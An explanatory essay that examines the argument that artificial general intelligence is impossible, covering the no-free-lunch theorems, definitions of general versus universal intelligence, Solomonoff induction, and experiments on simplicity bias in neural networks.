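# Is artificial general intelligence impossible? The argument from the limits of environments and tasks

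## What does the claim that AGI is impossible say, and what does it rest on?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do many kinds of work, unlike a chess program or a spam filter. People in the field disagree about how broad its abilities must be. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, requires every cognitive ability that humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, requires less. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) collected this and several other definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*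 and judged them inadequate.

Some researchers claim that AGI is impossible, not merely distant. One reason several of them give, the limitation argument, is that all intelligence is good only at certain tasks in certain environments. Whether this argument works depends mostly on what "general" means, so some definitions come first.

### Environments, tasks and weights

An agent is a person or program that acts, and an environment is the process it acts in, which returns observations in response to its actions. In a kitchen, for example, an agent turns a knob and sees a flame. A task is an environment together with a standard of success, so one kitchen holds many tasks, such as making a drinkable cup of coffee or an unburnt omelette. Goldfeder and colleagues recount that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a machine has to make coffee in a random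 kitchen. The standard in this test stays fixed while the environment changes.

A task distribution is a weighting that sets how often, or how heavily, each task counts. Take three kitchen machines, with made-up success rates:

| Machine | Coffee | Omelettes | Score in a café where 95% of orders are coffee | Score in a breakfast bar where half are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 98% | 10% | 93.6% | 54% |
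| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 98% | 14.4% | 54% |

Each score is the average of the two success rates, weighted by each item's share of orders. For machine A in the café, that is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 10 = 93.6, the highest score there. Machine B scores highest in the breakfast bar, although it is not the best at either coffee or omelettes. Which machine is best therefore depends on the distribution of orders.

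Universal intelligence is competence across all possible environments, or at least all computable ones, meaning those that some computer program could generate. Many of these are nothing like an ordinary kitchen. In one, for example, a stove knob might light the flame a thousand times and then flood the floor. Broad intelligence is competence across a wide but limited range of tasks, such as those people do or care about. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI into four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Only the first is universal. They also distinguish definitions that require the system to be able to do the tasks already from those that require only that it be able to learn them.

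Intelligence can be more or less general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, compares humans with octopuses in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, which is why humans have walked on the Moon and no octopus has. They could do so because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for learning from past experience to work there. MIRI grants that humans would fail too in a universe where the future bore no describable relation to the past, so human intelligence is not universal.

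### The argument in five steps

With those terms, the limitation argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is success at tasks in an environment.
2. No system does best over all tasks and all environments.
3. So every real system suits only a limited range of them.
4. AGI would have no such limit.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Step 1 is a choice of definition, and people who believe in general intelligence choose a similar one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a formal measure of universal intelligence, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

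The usual support for step 2 is the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning or search methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues add that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among n tasks, each gets 1/n of it on average, and that share goes to zero as n grows. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that each task needs its own separate share of energy. Someone who has learned to read does not have to relearn reading for each new book, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. The tasks people do obviously share a good deal of structure, though there may be too little across literally all tasks to matter.

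Step 3 follows if "limited" means only that some other system does better somewhere. But it is easy to read the word as "narrow" in the conclusion, and a limited range of tasks need not be narrow, since it can include every job that anyone has ever held.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on step 4. If "general" means universal, step 4 is true by definition, because a system that excelled in all possible environments would have no limit. Steps 2 and 3 rule out such a system, so the conclusion follows. If "general" means broad, step 4 is false, because a broad system by definition has a limit, though a distant one. Hassabis's AGI would do whatever a human mind can do, but could still be very bad at predicting what a randomly chosen computer program will print. OpenAI's could be worse than people at a fair amount of paid work and still qualify, because the charter requires it to outperform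 them only at "most" such work.

No key can open every possible lock, because two locks can require different cuts at the same point on the blade. But a master key can still open every lock in a particular building.

"General" must mean the same thing in steps 4 and 5, and in published arguments it sometimes does not. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because it covers all computable environments, which is fair on the universal reading. They also reject a definition by Morris and colleagues (2024), which requires performance at or above human level on "a wide range of tasks". They say that finite resources rule this out too, at least when the definition requires performance and not the ability to learn. But the energy argument depends on the number of tasks growing without limit, and a wide range of tasks can be finite. The definition by Morris and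 colleagues might be infeasible for some other reason, but that would need separate evidence.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, makes the same objection from the side of someone worried about AI. It calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting "as far as they go", because people need a system that does well in most environments, not all. The post then considers whether a more restrictive theorem might be true, under which any generalist would be pitifully weak compared with a specialist. Such a theorem would repair the argument on the broad reading, since the limit would then apply to the environments people care about. The post contains no such theorem but gives some reasons to take the possibility seriously, mainly that AI had by then often succeeded in narrow areas and stalled in general ones. Its writer still believes firmly that general intelligence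 is possible.

### Who concludes what

People who say that general intelligence does not exist expect very different things of machines.

François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, wrote in a 2017 essay that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. He was arguing against the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, and so on until people were far behind. Someone can reject that idea and still expect machines to reach human level. By 2019 Chollet was writing about how to measure "human-like general intelligence", though he added that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

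According to *Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to his 2022 interview on the podcast *The Inside View*, Richards studies what machine-learning algorithms have in common with the brain's cortex and holds posts at McGill University and the Mila institute. The interview contains the clearest statement of the limitation argument by anyone who holds it, partly because Richards explains what the proof doesn't cover. He said that if AGI means a system "literally good at anything", mathematics has shown that it cannot exist, because any learning algorithm will be either good at some things and bad at others or mediocre at everything. But he added that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody wants done, and that there is no proof for the tasks people might want done.

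Richards offered an expectation about those tasks. Designers have to choose which kinds of task a system will favor, and the range can be as wide as a human's. Humans prove that this much generality is possible, and he did not rule out a machine somewhat more general than humans. But he doubted that one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, devise new materials and also chat about a grandmother's visit. He expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation. He based this on how networks behaved at the time. Large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) transferred their skills very well to related language tasks, but only a little to distant tasks. Gato, a single network that DeepMind had trained on many different kinds of task, still gained more from training within a domain than from training across all of them, on his reading of the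 results. Some of that is to be expected, since for a fixed amount of training, examples closer to the task help more. Unlike a theorem, a finding about the networks of 2022 may also stop holding as networks change.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects mainly to the term. On a podcast in late 2025, he called general intelligence "complete BS" because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and he considers human intelligence specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the remark and Hassabis's retort that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Earlier that year, in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta, where he then worked, preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

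LeCun rejects the term AGI, but he told The Next Web (2024) that "Eventually, machines will surpass human intelligence", though he added that it would take a while. He took both positions in a single lecture, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. He does rule out one route, saying at Davos in January 2026 that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, as Kahn reported. LeCun also co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which proposes replacing AGI with the goal of a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and to useful tasks beyond human reach. Its four co-authors would rather combine specialists than build one uniform model, but their goal still covers more tasks than OpenAI's charter does. They argue that definitions pitched at the human range are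 inconsistent because they call something general that is not. They answer the objection that this is semantics by saying that semantics matter when a word names the goal of a whole field. That may be true, but it supports renaming the goal and gives no reason to think that researchers will fail to reach it.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2025) use AGI in its broad sense, to mean an AI that could equal or exceed human intelligence. They argue that it is impossible for mathematical reasons. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe the claim as "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They base this claim on the argument that nobody can build adequate mathematical models of complex systems such as the human mind.

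The strength of Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim is open to argument. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a response to their book, argues that they show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith accept for the sake of argument that a computer might in principle simulate a brain, but they insist that in practice nobody could ever obtain the model to run.

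These four are on the same side, but they disagree about human beings. Chollet and LeCun say that general intelligence does not exist because even humans lack it. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligence is the human brain's ability to respond adequately to new kinds of situation without any preparation, and that machines will never have it. Together, their positions do not make a stronger case. If human intelligence is as specialised as LeCun thinks, a machine would only have to match a specialist, and the limitation argument gives no reason why it couldn't.

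### Three stronger forms

An argument against AGI in the broad sense needs a premise about tasks that humans can do, though one indispensable task is enough. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, use conversation as that task. They argue that AGI would have to be able to emulate human dialogue, but that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and so no program that implements one. They conclude that AGI is impossible. The argument uses "general" in the same sense throughout, and its success depends on whether the claim about dialogue is true.

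Three arguments of this more ambitious kind often go under the same slogan as the five steps, and each supplies a different premise.

**The environment caps what intelligence achieves.** Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary of his own essay, which includes the claim that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". This premise would replace step 3. Step 3 limits the range of tasks a system suits, whereas the new premise limits how much any system can accomplish, however wide its range. Under this premise, a better brain in the same surroundings gets little more done past some point. If true, this counts against an intelligence explosion. It does not count against human-level AGI, because people reached human level in these surroundings, so the cap cannot be lower than that.

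**No program stays competent in open-ended environments.** This version replaces step 2 with the premise that no program stays competent in an environment that keeps producing situations unlike those in its training data. The premise concerns the world people live in rather than all possible worlds. Step 4 then becomes the claim that AGI would have to stay competent in such an environment, since people do. Both claims can be read in the broad sense, and together they do imply that AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith defend this version, and they are the only people described here who conclude that machines will never match human beings.

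**Human-like behaviour is too hard to learn.** On this version, a program that behaves like a person may well exist, but no feasible amount of computation would find it from examples of what people do. This also replaces step 2, with a claim about how much computation the search would take. Landgrebe and Smith make a related point about the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. The theorems guarantee that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. To make AGI impossible, though, the premise has to cover every way of arriving at the program, including design by hand, because engineers could respond to a limit on one training method by looking for another.

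## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

Step 2 of the limitation argument, that no system does best over all tasks and all environments, usually rests on two theorems from the 1990s. One is about learning, here meaning guessing the labels of new cases from the labels of old ones. The other is about search, or looking for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. The theorems are correct, but they compare methods by an unusual kind of average, and most of what people infer from them depends on that average.

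### A learner with three inputs

Three inputs, a, b and c, can each be labelled 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to label them all. Each of the eight is a possible target function, the true labelling that the learner is trying to find. The learner sees the labels of a and b and has to guess the label of c. One rule for guessing is to copy a's label, and another is to reverse it.

| a | b | c | Copying a | Reversing a |
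| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each of these rules is right on four of the eight functions, and so is every other rule, including one that always guesses 0. Whatever labels the learner sees on a and b, exactly two functions fit them, one with c = 0 and one with c = 1, so any guess is right on one of the two. There are four possible pairs of labels, so every rule is right on four functions.

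If we remove the two functions in which a and b agree but c differs, 001 and 110, copying is right on four of the remaining six, reversing on two, and always guessing 0 on three. The rules are the same, but copying has an inductive bias that happens to suit the shorter list of possible problems.

### The learning theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that the tie in the full table is general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, set out a simple version of the result for two labels. Let X be a finite set of inputs, and let a learning algorithm A see the true labels of some of them but not all. Write err(A, f) for the share of the unseen inputs that A mislabels when f is the target function. Then for every A,

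(1 / 2^|X|) × Σ err(A, f) = 1/2,

where |X| is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all 2^|X| target functions. In words, every algorithm gets half of the unseen labels wrong on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The most important assumption is that the average gives every target function the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, like several earlier critics, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all labellings are equally likely, the label of an unseen input is a coin toss, however many other labels the learner has seen.

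A second assumption is that only errors on unseen inputs count. Most of learning theory counts errors on all inputs, and by that measure some learners do better than others. In the example, a learner that remembers the labels of a and b and guesses the label of c gets a sixth of the labels wrong on average, while one that forgets them and guesses all three gets half wrong. Ignoring seen inputs still seems fair in an argument about general intelligence, since a learner that can only repeat answers it was given hasn't learned much.

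The theorem also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Wolpert (1995) noted in a working paper that under some other measures, such as squared error, some algorithms beat others even without assumptions about the problems. If the possible labels are 0, 5 and 10, always guessing 5 gives an average squared error of about 17, against about 42 for always guessing 0. But a learner that always guesses 5 ignores its data, so this exception is little help to anyone hoping for a universal learner.

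Finally, the theorem does not account for computing time. It treats an algorithm as a table of which guesses follow from which data, so two programs that make the same guesses count as the same algorithm, even if one takes a second and the other a century.

Blake Richards's summary is that any learning algorithm is either good at some things and bad at others or mediocre at everything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald work through a small example that matches this. Someone predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Each algorithm is right on all three days in one history, wrong on all three in another, wrong once in three histories and wrong twice in the remaining three. The only way to avoid doing badly in some histories is to hedge. Someone who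 puts the chance of tasty oatmeal at 50% every morning has an error of one half in every history.

### The search theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume a finite set of options, a finite set of possible values, and a function f that gives each option its value. In a search for the cheapest day to fly, for example, the options are dates and the values are fares. At each step, a search algorithm picks an option it has not yet tried, using only the values it has seen so far. After m steps it has a list of m values, and its score can be anything that depends only on that list, such as the lowest value found.

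Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, write the theorem as a statement about counts. For any two algorithms A and B, any number of tries m and any score k,

number of functions f on which A scores k after m tries = number of functions f on which B scores k after m tries.

The two algorithms therefore have the same average result and the same number of excellent, middling and terrible results. An algorithm that climbs hills in search of the highest point does no better over all possible landscapes than one that walks downhill or one that jumps at random.

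As with learning, the tie requires an even average over all functions. Wolpert and Macready don't count repeat visits to the same option, which many real algorithms make, and they say their results don't cover measures such as running time. They also exclude methods such as branch and bound, which use knowledge of how the cost of a whole solution builds up from its parts. Similarly, the theorem doesn't cover a traveller who can work out the cheapest date from the airline's pricing rules without checking any dates.

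Wolpert and Macready point out that even where the theorem holds, algorithm A might beat algorithm B by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it narrowly on many others. Their totals would still be equal, but someone who mainly wanted to avoid very bad results could have a reason to prefer A.

### Which sets of problems produce a tie

The search theorem also holds for some sets smaller than the set of all functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition in 2001. When every function in a set F is equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average over F if and only if F is closed under permutation. This means that reshuffling a function's costs among the options always gives a function in F. In symbols, if f is in F and π is any permutation of the options, then f∘π is in F too.

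The three-input example can serve as a search problem where the goal is to find a label of 1 within two tries. Trying any two inputs succeeds on six of the eight functions. Removing 001 and 110 leaves a set that is not closed, because it contains 010 but not 001, which is the same function with the last two labels swapped. Trying a and b now succeeds on five of the six remaining functions, while trying a and c succeeds on only four.

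A closed set can be small and orderly. For example, suppose a prize is behind one of a million doors. The million possible problems form a closed set, and if every door is equally likely, every order of opening the doors takes 500,000.5 tries on average. The theorem therefore applies even to some sets of problems that can be described in one sentence.

In *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, Igel and Toussaint (2003) counted the closed sets and showed that they make up a smaller fraction of all sets as the number of inputs grows. With labels of 0 and 1, a closed set that contains one function must contain every function with the same number of 1s. With three inputs, a function can have zero, one, two or three 1s, so the eight functions fall into four groups, and a closed set contains all of a group or none of it. That makes 2^4 − 1 = 15 closed sets out of 2^8 −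 1 = 255 non-empty sets, or about 6%. With eight inputs there are nine groups and 256 functions, and the fraction drops to (2^9 − 1) / (2^256 − 1), roughly 10^−74.

This number is less decisive than it looks because it gives every set of problems the same weight, and people don't choose their problems at random. Critics object to the same sort of even average in the original theorems. Igel and Toussaint recognised this weakness and offered a second argument. Suppose that some options are neighbours, as Monday and Tuesday are, and that costs never jump between neighbours by the largest amount possible. Such a set of problems cannot be closed, because some reshuffling would put the highest cost right next to the lowest. This argument is better because it depends on a property that someone could check in a real set of problems.

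If the condition fails, it follows only that at least two algorithms differ under some measure of performance, perhaps by very little. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

Their 2004 paper extends the condition to problems that are not equally likely. All algorithms tie if and only if functions that are reshufflings of each other always have the same probability. A randomly chosen distribution meets this condition with probability zero. Again, the advantage may be tiny, since a distribution that narrowly misses the condition produces a near tie.

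### Agents that act

Labelling inputs and trying options are simpler than acting in an environment, where an agent's actions affect what happens next. Hibbard (2008) proved a no-free-lunch result for this case in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. Each environment is a finite machine with numbered states and a table that lists the reward, observation and next state for each combination of state and action. All machines with the same number of states count equally, and an agent's measured intelligence is its average reward over all of them.

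Hibbard adds one condition, that an environment never returns to a state it has left. Every agent then gets the same score,

V = (sum of the possible rewards) / (number of possible rewards).

If the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent scores 0.5, whether it plans carefully or always presses the same button.

The proof pairs environments that differ in only one reward. Changing the reward in any one entry of an environment's table produces another environment on the list, with the same weight. The agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that entry, because until then it has seen the same things. It can never return to that entry to use what it learns there. So at every step each reward turns up equally often, whatever the agent does.

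Without the condition, agents might no longer tie, since one that found a button that gave a high reward could return to the same state and press it again. The search theorem rules out a similar advantage by ignoring repeat visits. Hibbard argues that the condition is realistic because, under the second law of thermodynamics, the universe never exactly repeats itself.

Under this weighting, an environment's past gives no information about its future. Hibbard takes this as a reason to choose a different weighting, and does not conclude that all agents are equally intelligent. People cope with a world that never exactly repeats by noticing when a new situation resembles an old one. This would not help in an evenly weighted collection of tables, where two similar states are no more likely than any other two to give similar rewards.

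### What Wolpert takes the theorems to imply

Wolpert has never argued that all methods work equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote the 1996 paper as stressing that "no claim is being made" to that effect. The theorems average over an even distribution as a tool for proving other things, and Wolpert (2020) wrote in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that "in no sense should they be interpreted as advocating such a distribution".

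The result that Wolpert puts at the centre is a formula for how well a search algorithm A does when the problems have any probabilities at all. In simplified form,

probability that A scores k = Σ P(f) × D(f, A),

where P(f) is the probability of problem f, and D(f, A) is 1 if A scores k on f and 0 if it doesn't. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the table of kitchen machines, with problems in place of orders. P(f) describes the world and contains nothing about the algorithm, while D(f, A) describes the algorithm and contains nothing about the world. How well A does depends on how well the two fit together.

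Wolpert concludes from this that to justify a method, someone has to say in which direction the distribution of problems is uneven. People who dismiss the theorems tend to miss this when they reply only that real problems are not evenly distributed. If the two functions removed from the three-input table had been 000 and 111, the distribution would have been just as uneven, but reversing would have been right on four of the remaining six functions and copying on two.

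Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A scientist tests each method on data held back from its training and picks the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all target functions, the two perform equally well. Wolpert admits that it is hard to produce functions on which anti-cross-validation does better, or to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. In Wolpert's view, scientists who rely on held-out tests are therefore making an assumption about P(f) that nobody has managed to write down.

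Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because Wolpert asks users of an algorithm to show that the world favors it but has not justified weighting learning problems equally, or even the idea that the universe assigns probabilities to them. They also argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is an explicit set of hypotheses. Such a method can have a proven advantage relative to whatever model its user supplies, without any general claim about the world.

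This is a good defence of ordinary machine learning, but it wouldn't work for a universal learner. A system that used its data to choose its own models would, as a whole, still be a fixed rule for turning data into guesses, so the theorem would apply to it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with Wolpert that any such rule must have an inductive bias, which is the point that matters for the limitation argument.

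### No best method, and no limit on breadth

Step 2 does not need the even average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald extract a weaker statement that requires no list of probabilities: for any rule for drawing conclusions from data, there is some situation in which that rule does badly and another rule does well. In the three-input example, copying fails on 001 and reversing succeeds. This weaker statement is enough to show that no method is best without assumptions.

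Even a very simple learner can succeed on a huge number of target functions if it has an assumption to work with. Suppose 200 inputs with binary labels come in 100 pairs, and the learner sees the label of one input in each pair and guesses that the other has the same label. There are 2^200 possible target functions, and the labels match within every pair in only 2^100 of them, a tiny fraction. Averaged over all the functions, the learner gets half of the unseen labels wrong, as the theorem requires. But it makes no mistakes on the functions where the labels match, and there are more than 10^30 of those.

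Those 10^30 problems are all alike in one respect, so they represent the variety of human work poorly. Averaging over all possible functions can't show whether cooking, translation and bridge design have enough in common for one system to exploit, because that depends on the tasks themselves.

In some settings, the range of cases in which a method succeeds can always grow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by Gordon Belot (2021) on learners that use computation to predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Under the standards of success Belot considers, no learner is best, because for every learner there is another that succeeds wherever the first one does and in further cases.

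## Do theorems about all possible tasks apply to the tasks the world sets?

The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible problem the same weight, and almost all possible problems have no pattern. The usual reply to the limitation argument is that the world's problems, by contrast, are full of regularities, so a learner with an inductive bias towards regularity can do well on many of them and rarely meets the ones it does badly on.

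Counting programs shows how rare patterns are among all possible strings. A string of n bits can be shortened by k bits if some program of n − k bits or fewer prints it. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) such programs, and each prints at most one string, so less than a fraction 2^(1−k) of the 2^n strings can be shortened this much. For k = 10 that is fewer than one string in 512, and for k = 100 it is fewer than one in 10^29. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and by this measure nearly all strings are about as complex as they can be.

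### Four ways to predict a coin

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Eliezer Yudkowsky used coin flips to argue that some predictors are more general than others because they do well in more of the environments the real world is likely to produce. The coin can be any source of heads and tails, fair or biased, random or orderly.

The least general of Yudkowsky's predictors always gives heads a probability of 0.73. The next is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every frequency of heads as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads the probability

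(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip and 151/227, or about 0.67, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A person is more general still, because people notice patterns in the order of the flips, which Laplace's rule ignores. The table shows the probability that each would give to heads on the next flip.

| Flips so far | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule | A person looking for patterns |
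| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 heads and 75 tails in no clear order | 73% | 67% | roughly two thirds |
| 7 heads and 93 tails in no clear order | 73% | 8% | under a tenth |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated 75 times | 73% | 33% | nearly 100% |

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed rule is exactly right from the first flip, while Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to settle close to 73%. But Laplace's rule also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, while the fixed rule's predictions for that coin never improve.

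This extra generality does little harm even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose that 100 flips give exactly 50 heads. Someone who predicted 50-50 every time gave that sequence a probability of 2^−100, and Laplace's rule gives it about an eighth of that. But if the 100 flips include only 7 heads, Laplace's rule gives the sequence about 8 × 10^17 times the probability that 50-50 does. Probabilities must add up to one, so a predictor can only favor some sequences at the expense of others. Laplace's rule takes a little probability from each of a huge number of balanced sequences and gives a lot to the much smaller number of lopsided ones.

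The person's advantage over Laplace's rule also depends on the world. It would disappear in a universe where heads and tails were equally likely to follow a thousand perfect alternations. People who look for patterns will also sometimes see one in a random sequence.

### The most general predictor, which nobody can run

Solomonoff induction, a method from 1964, is at the top of Yudkowsky's ordering. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. It drops the programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Suppose that a 10-bit program prints heads, tails, tails forever, and that a 40-bit program prints that pattern 75 times and then only tails. Both fit the last row of the table, but the shorter program has about a billion times the weight, so the method strongly favors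 its prediction.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) sets out what Solomonoff induction guarantees. The loss on each prediction is measured in bits, so giving a probability of 1/2 to what actually happens loses one bit and giving it 1/4 loses two. On any sequence, the total loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of another prediction program by at most about the length of that program in bits. A 1,000-bit program can therefore do better by at most about 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

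No computer can carry out the method, because no computer can count the votes. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general procedure can identify all of them. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable.

No computable method can take its place as the most general predictor either. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence that it gets wrong every time by making each bit the opposite of its prediction. This sequence is perfectly regular, since a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing its answers. A better predictor could learn this sequence too, but the same method would produce another sequence that it gets wrong. Belot also proves that, in a technical sense,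 the computable sequences on which a computable predictor succeeds are far rarer than those on which it fails.

Still, a sequence whose every term is the opposite of one particular predictor's guess would be unusual outside a proof, unless an opponent were choosing it.

### Why useful functions might be simple

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look to physics for the source of the world's regularity. They start from the puzzle of how neural networks can tell cats from dogs. A grey image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for sorting such images would need a separate probability for each one, far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers sort the images well, so the rule they need must be very unusual.

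Several features of physical laws make such rules more likely. Their formulas usually multiply only two to four variables together, things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and the same laws hold at different places and times. Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a microphone that records the air pressure at n moments. If the formula for the probability of a recording multiplies at most two pressures together, it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 adjustable numbers. That falls to 2n if only neighbouring moments interact, and to 3 if the formula is also the same at all times. For 1,000 moments, the count falls from 501,501 to 2,000 and then to 3.

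Complicated things also tend to arise in fairly simple stages. Galaxies, for example, formed from hydrogen under laws with 32 parameters. A network with many layers can work backwards through such stages one at a time.

These reasons apply best to natural data such as sounds and photographs. Most paid work deals with things people have made, and Lin and colleagues say only that they expect drawings, text and music to resemble the natural data that inspired them much more than they resemble random functions. They also warn that even a simple process can produce very complicated data if some of its variables are not recorded.

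Their argument is about whether a small network for the task exists. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) points out that finding it is a separate problem. For example, an encrypted file of a million zeros can be described briefly by the cipher, the key and the number of zeros, but it looks random to anyone without the key. Low complexity therefore does not guarantee that a learner can find the pattern in a reasonable time.

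### Tests on data and networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data is simple and whether neural networks have a matching bias. To test the data, they compressed a large set of Amazon reviews with an ordinary program. The result was 393 MB, compared with 837 MB when they shuffled the data first. If the original text had been a random draw from all possible texts, the chance of compressing it that well would have been less than 10^−1,292,913,987. This number shows how far real data can be from the theorems' average, which weights all possibilities equally, though nobody believed that Amazon reviews were random.

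They took a kind of network designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually belong together, and trained it on tables of data, including ones for predicting airline delays and clicks. They turned each row into an image by making every column a pixel, so being neighbours no longer meant that two pixels were related. The networks still predicted well on new rows. A bound based on how far the trained network can be compressed accounts for most of this success, which suggests that a general preference for simple rules was enough.

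They also gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences that came from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is (2 + i) × i for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. GPT-3 had been trained on a huge amount of text, so they repeated the test in a simpler form on untrained versions of GPT-2, with random settings. These networks also favored simple sequences, strongly when the sequences were 10 bits long but only very slightly at 100 bits. They measured the complexity of the 100-bit sequences by the length of the shortest block that gives the whole sequence when repeated. This length averaged 98.36 for random bits, 98.00 for the largest untrained network and 46.34 for the same network after training. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference of 0.36 cannot be chance, but nearly all of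 the preference for simplicity on this test came from the training data.

Goldblum and colleagues' last experiment addressed the common advice to use small networks for small datasets and large networks for large ones. They averaged the outputs of a small image network, GoogLeNet, and a large one, ViT, with a penalty for relying on the large one. They did this on two small collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a large one, ImageNet.

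| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both, with a preference for GoogLeNet | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination was about as accurate as the better network on two of the datasets and three points worse on the other. This is evidence that one learning procedure can suit datasets of different sizes. We can learn little from it about whether one trained system can do very different jobs, since all three datasets are for sorting images and the combination contains a network specialized for each size.

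Goldblum and colleagues say they can't be sure their findings hold for all data, because no mathematical proof can establish what real data is like. Their sample may also be easier to learn from than real data in general, since people mostly collect and label data when they expect to find a pattern in it.

Later papers go further and treat large language models as rough versions of Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents a proof that their training approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs. But *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that Solomonoff's guarantee holds for the ideal method and does not automatically carry over to transformers, the type of network behind these models. Some experimental evidence supports a resemblance. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026)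 describes a study in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several types of network on the output of randomly chosen programs. Transformers predicted it best, though they did worse on sequences of unfamiliar lengths.

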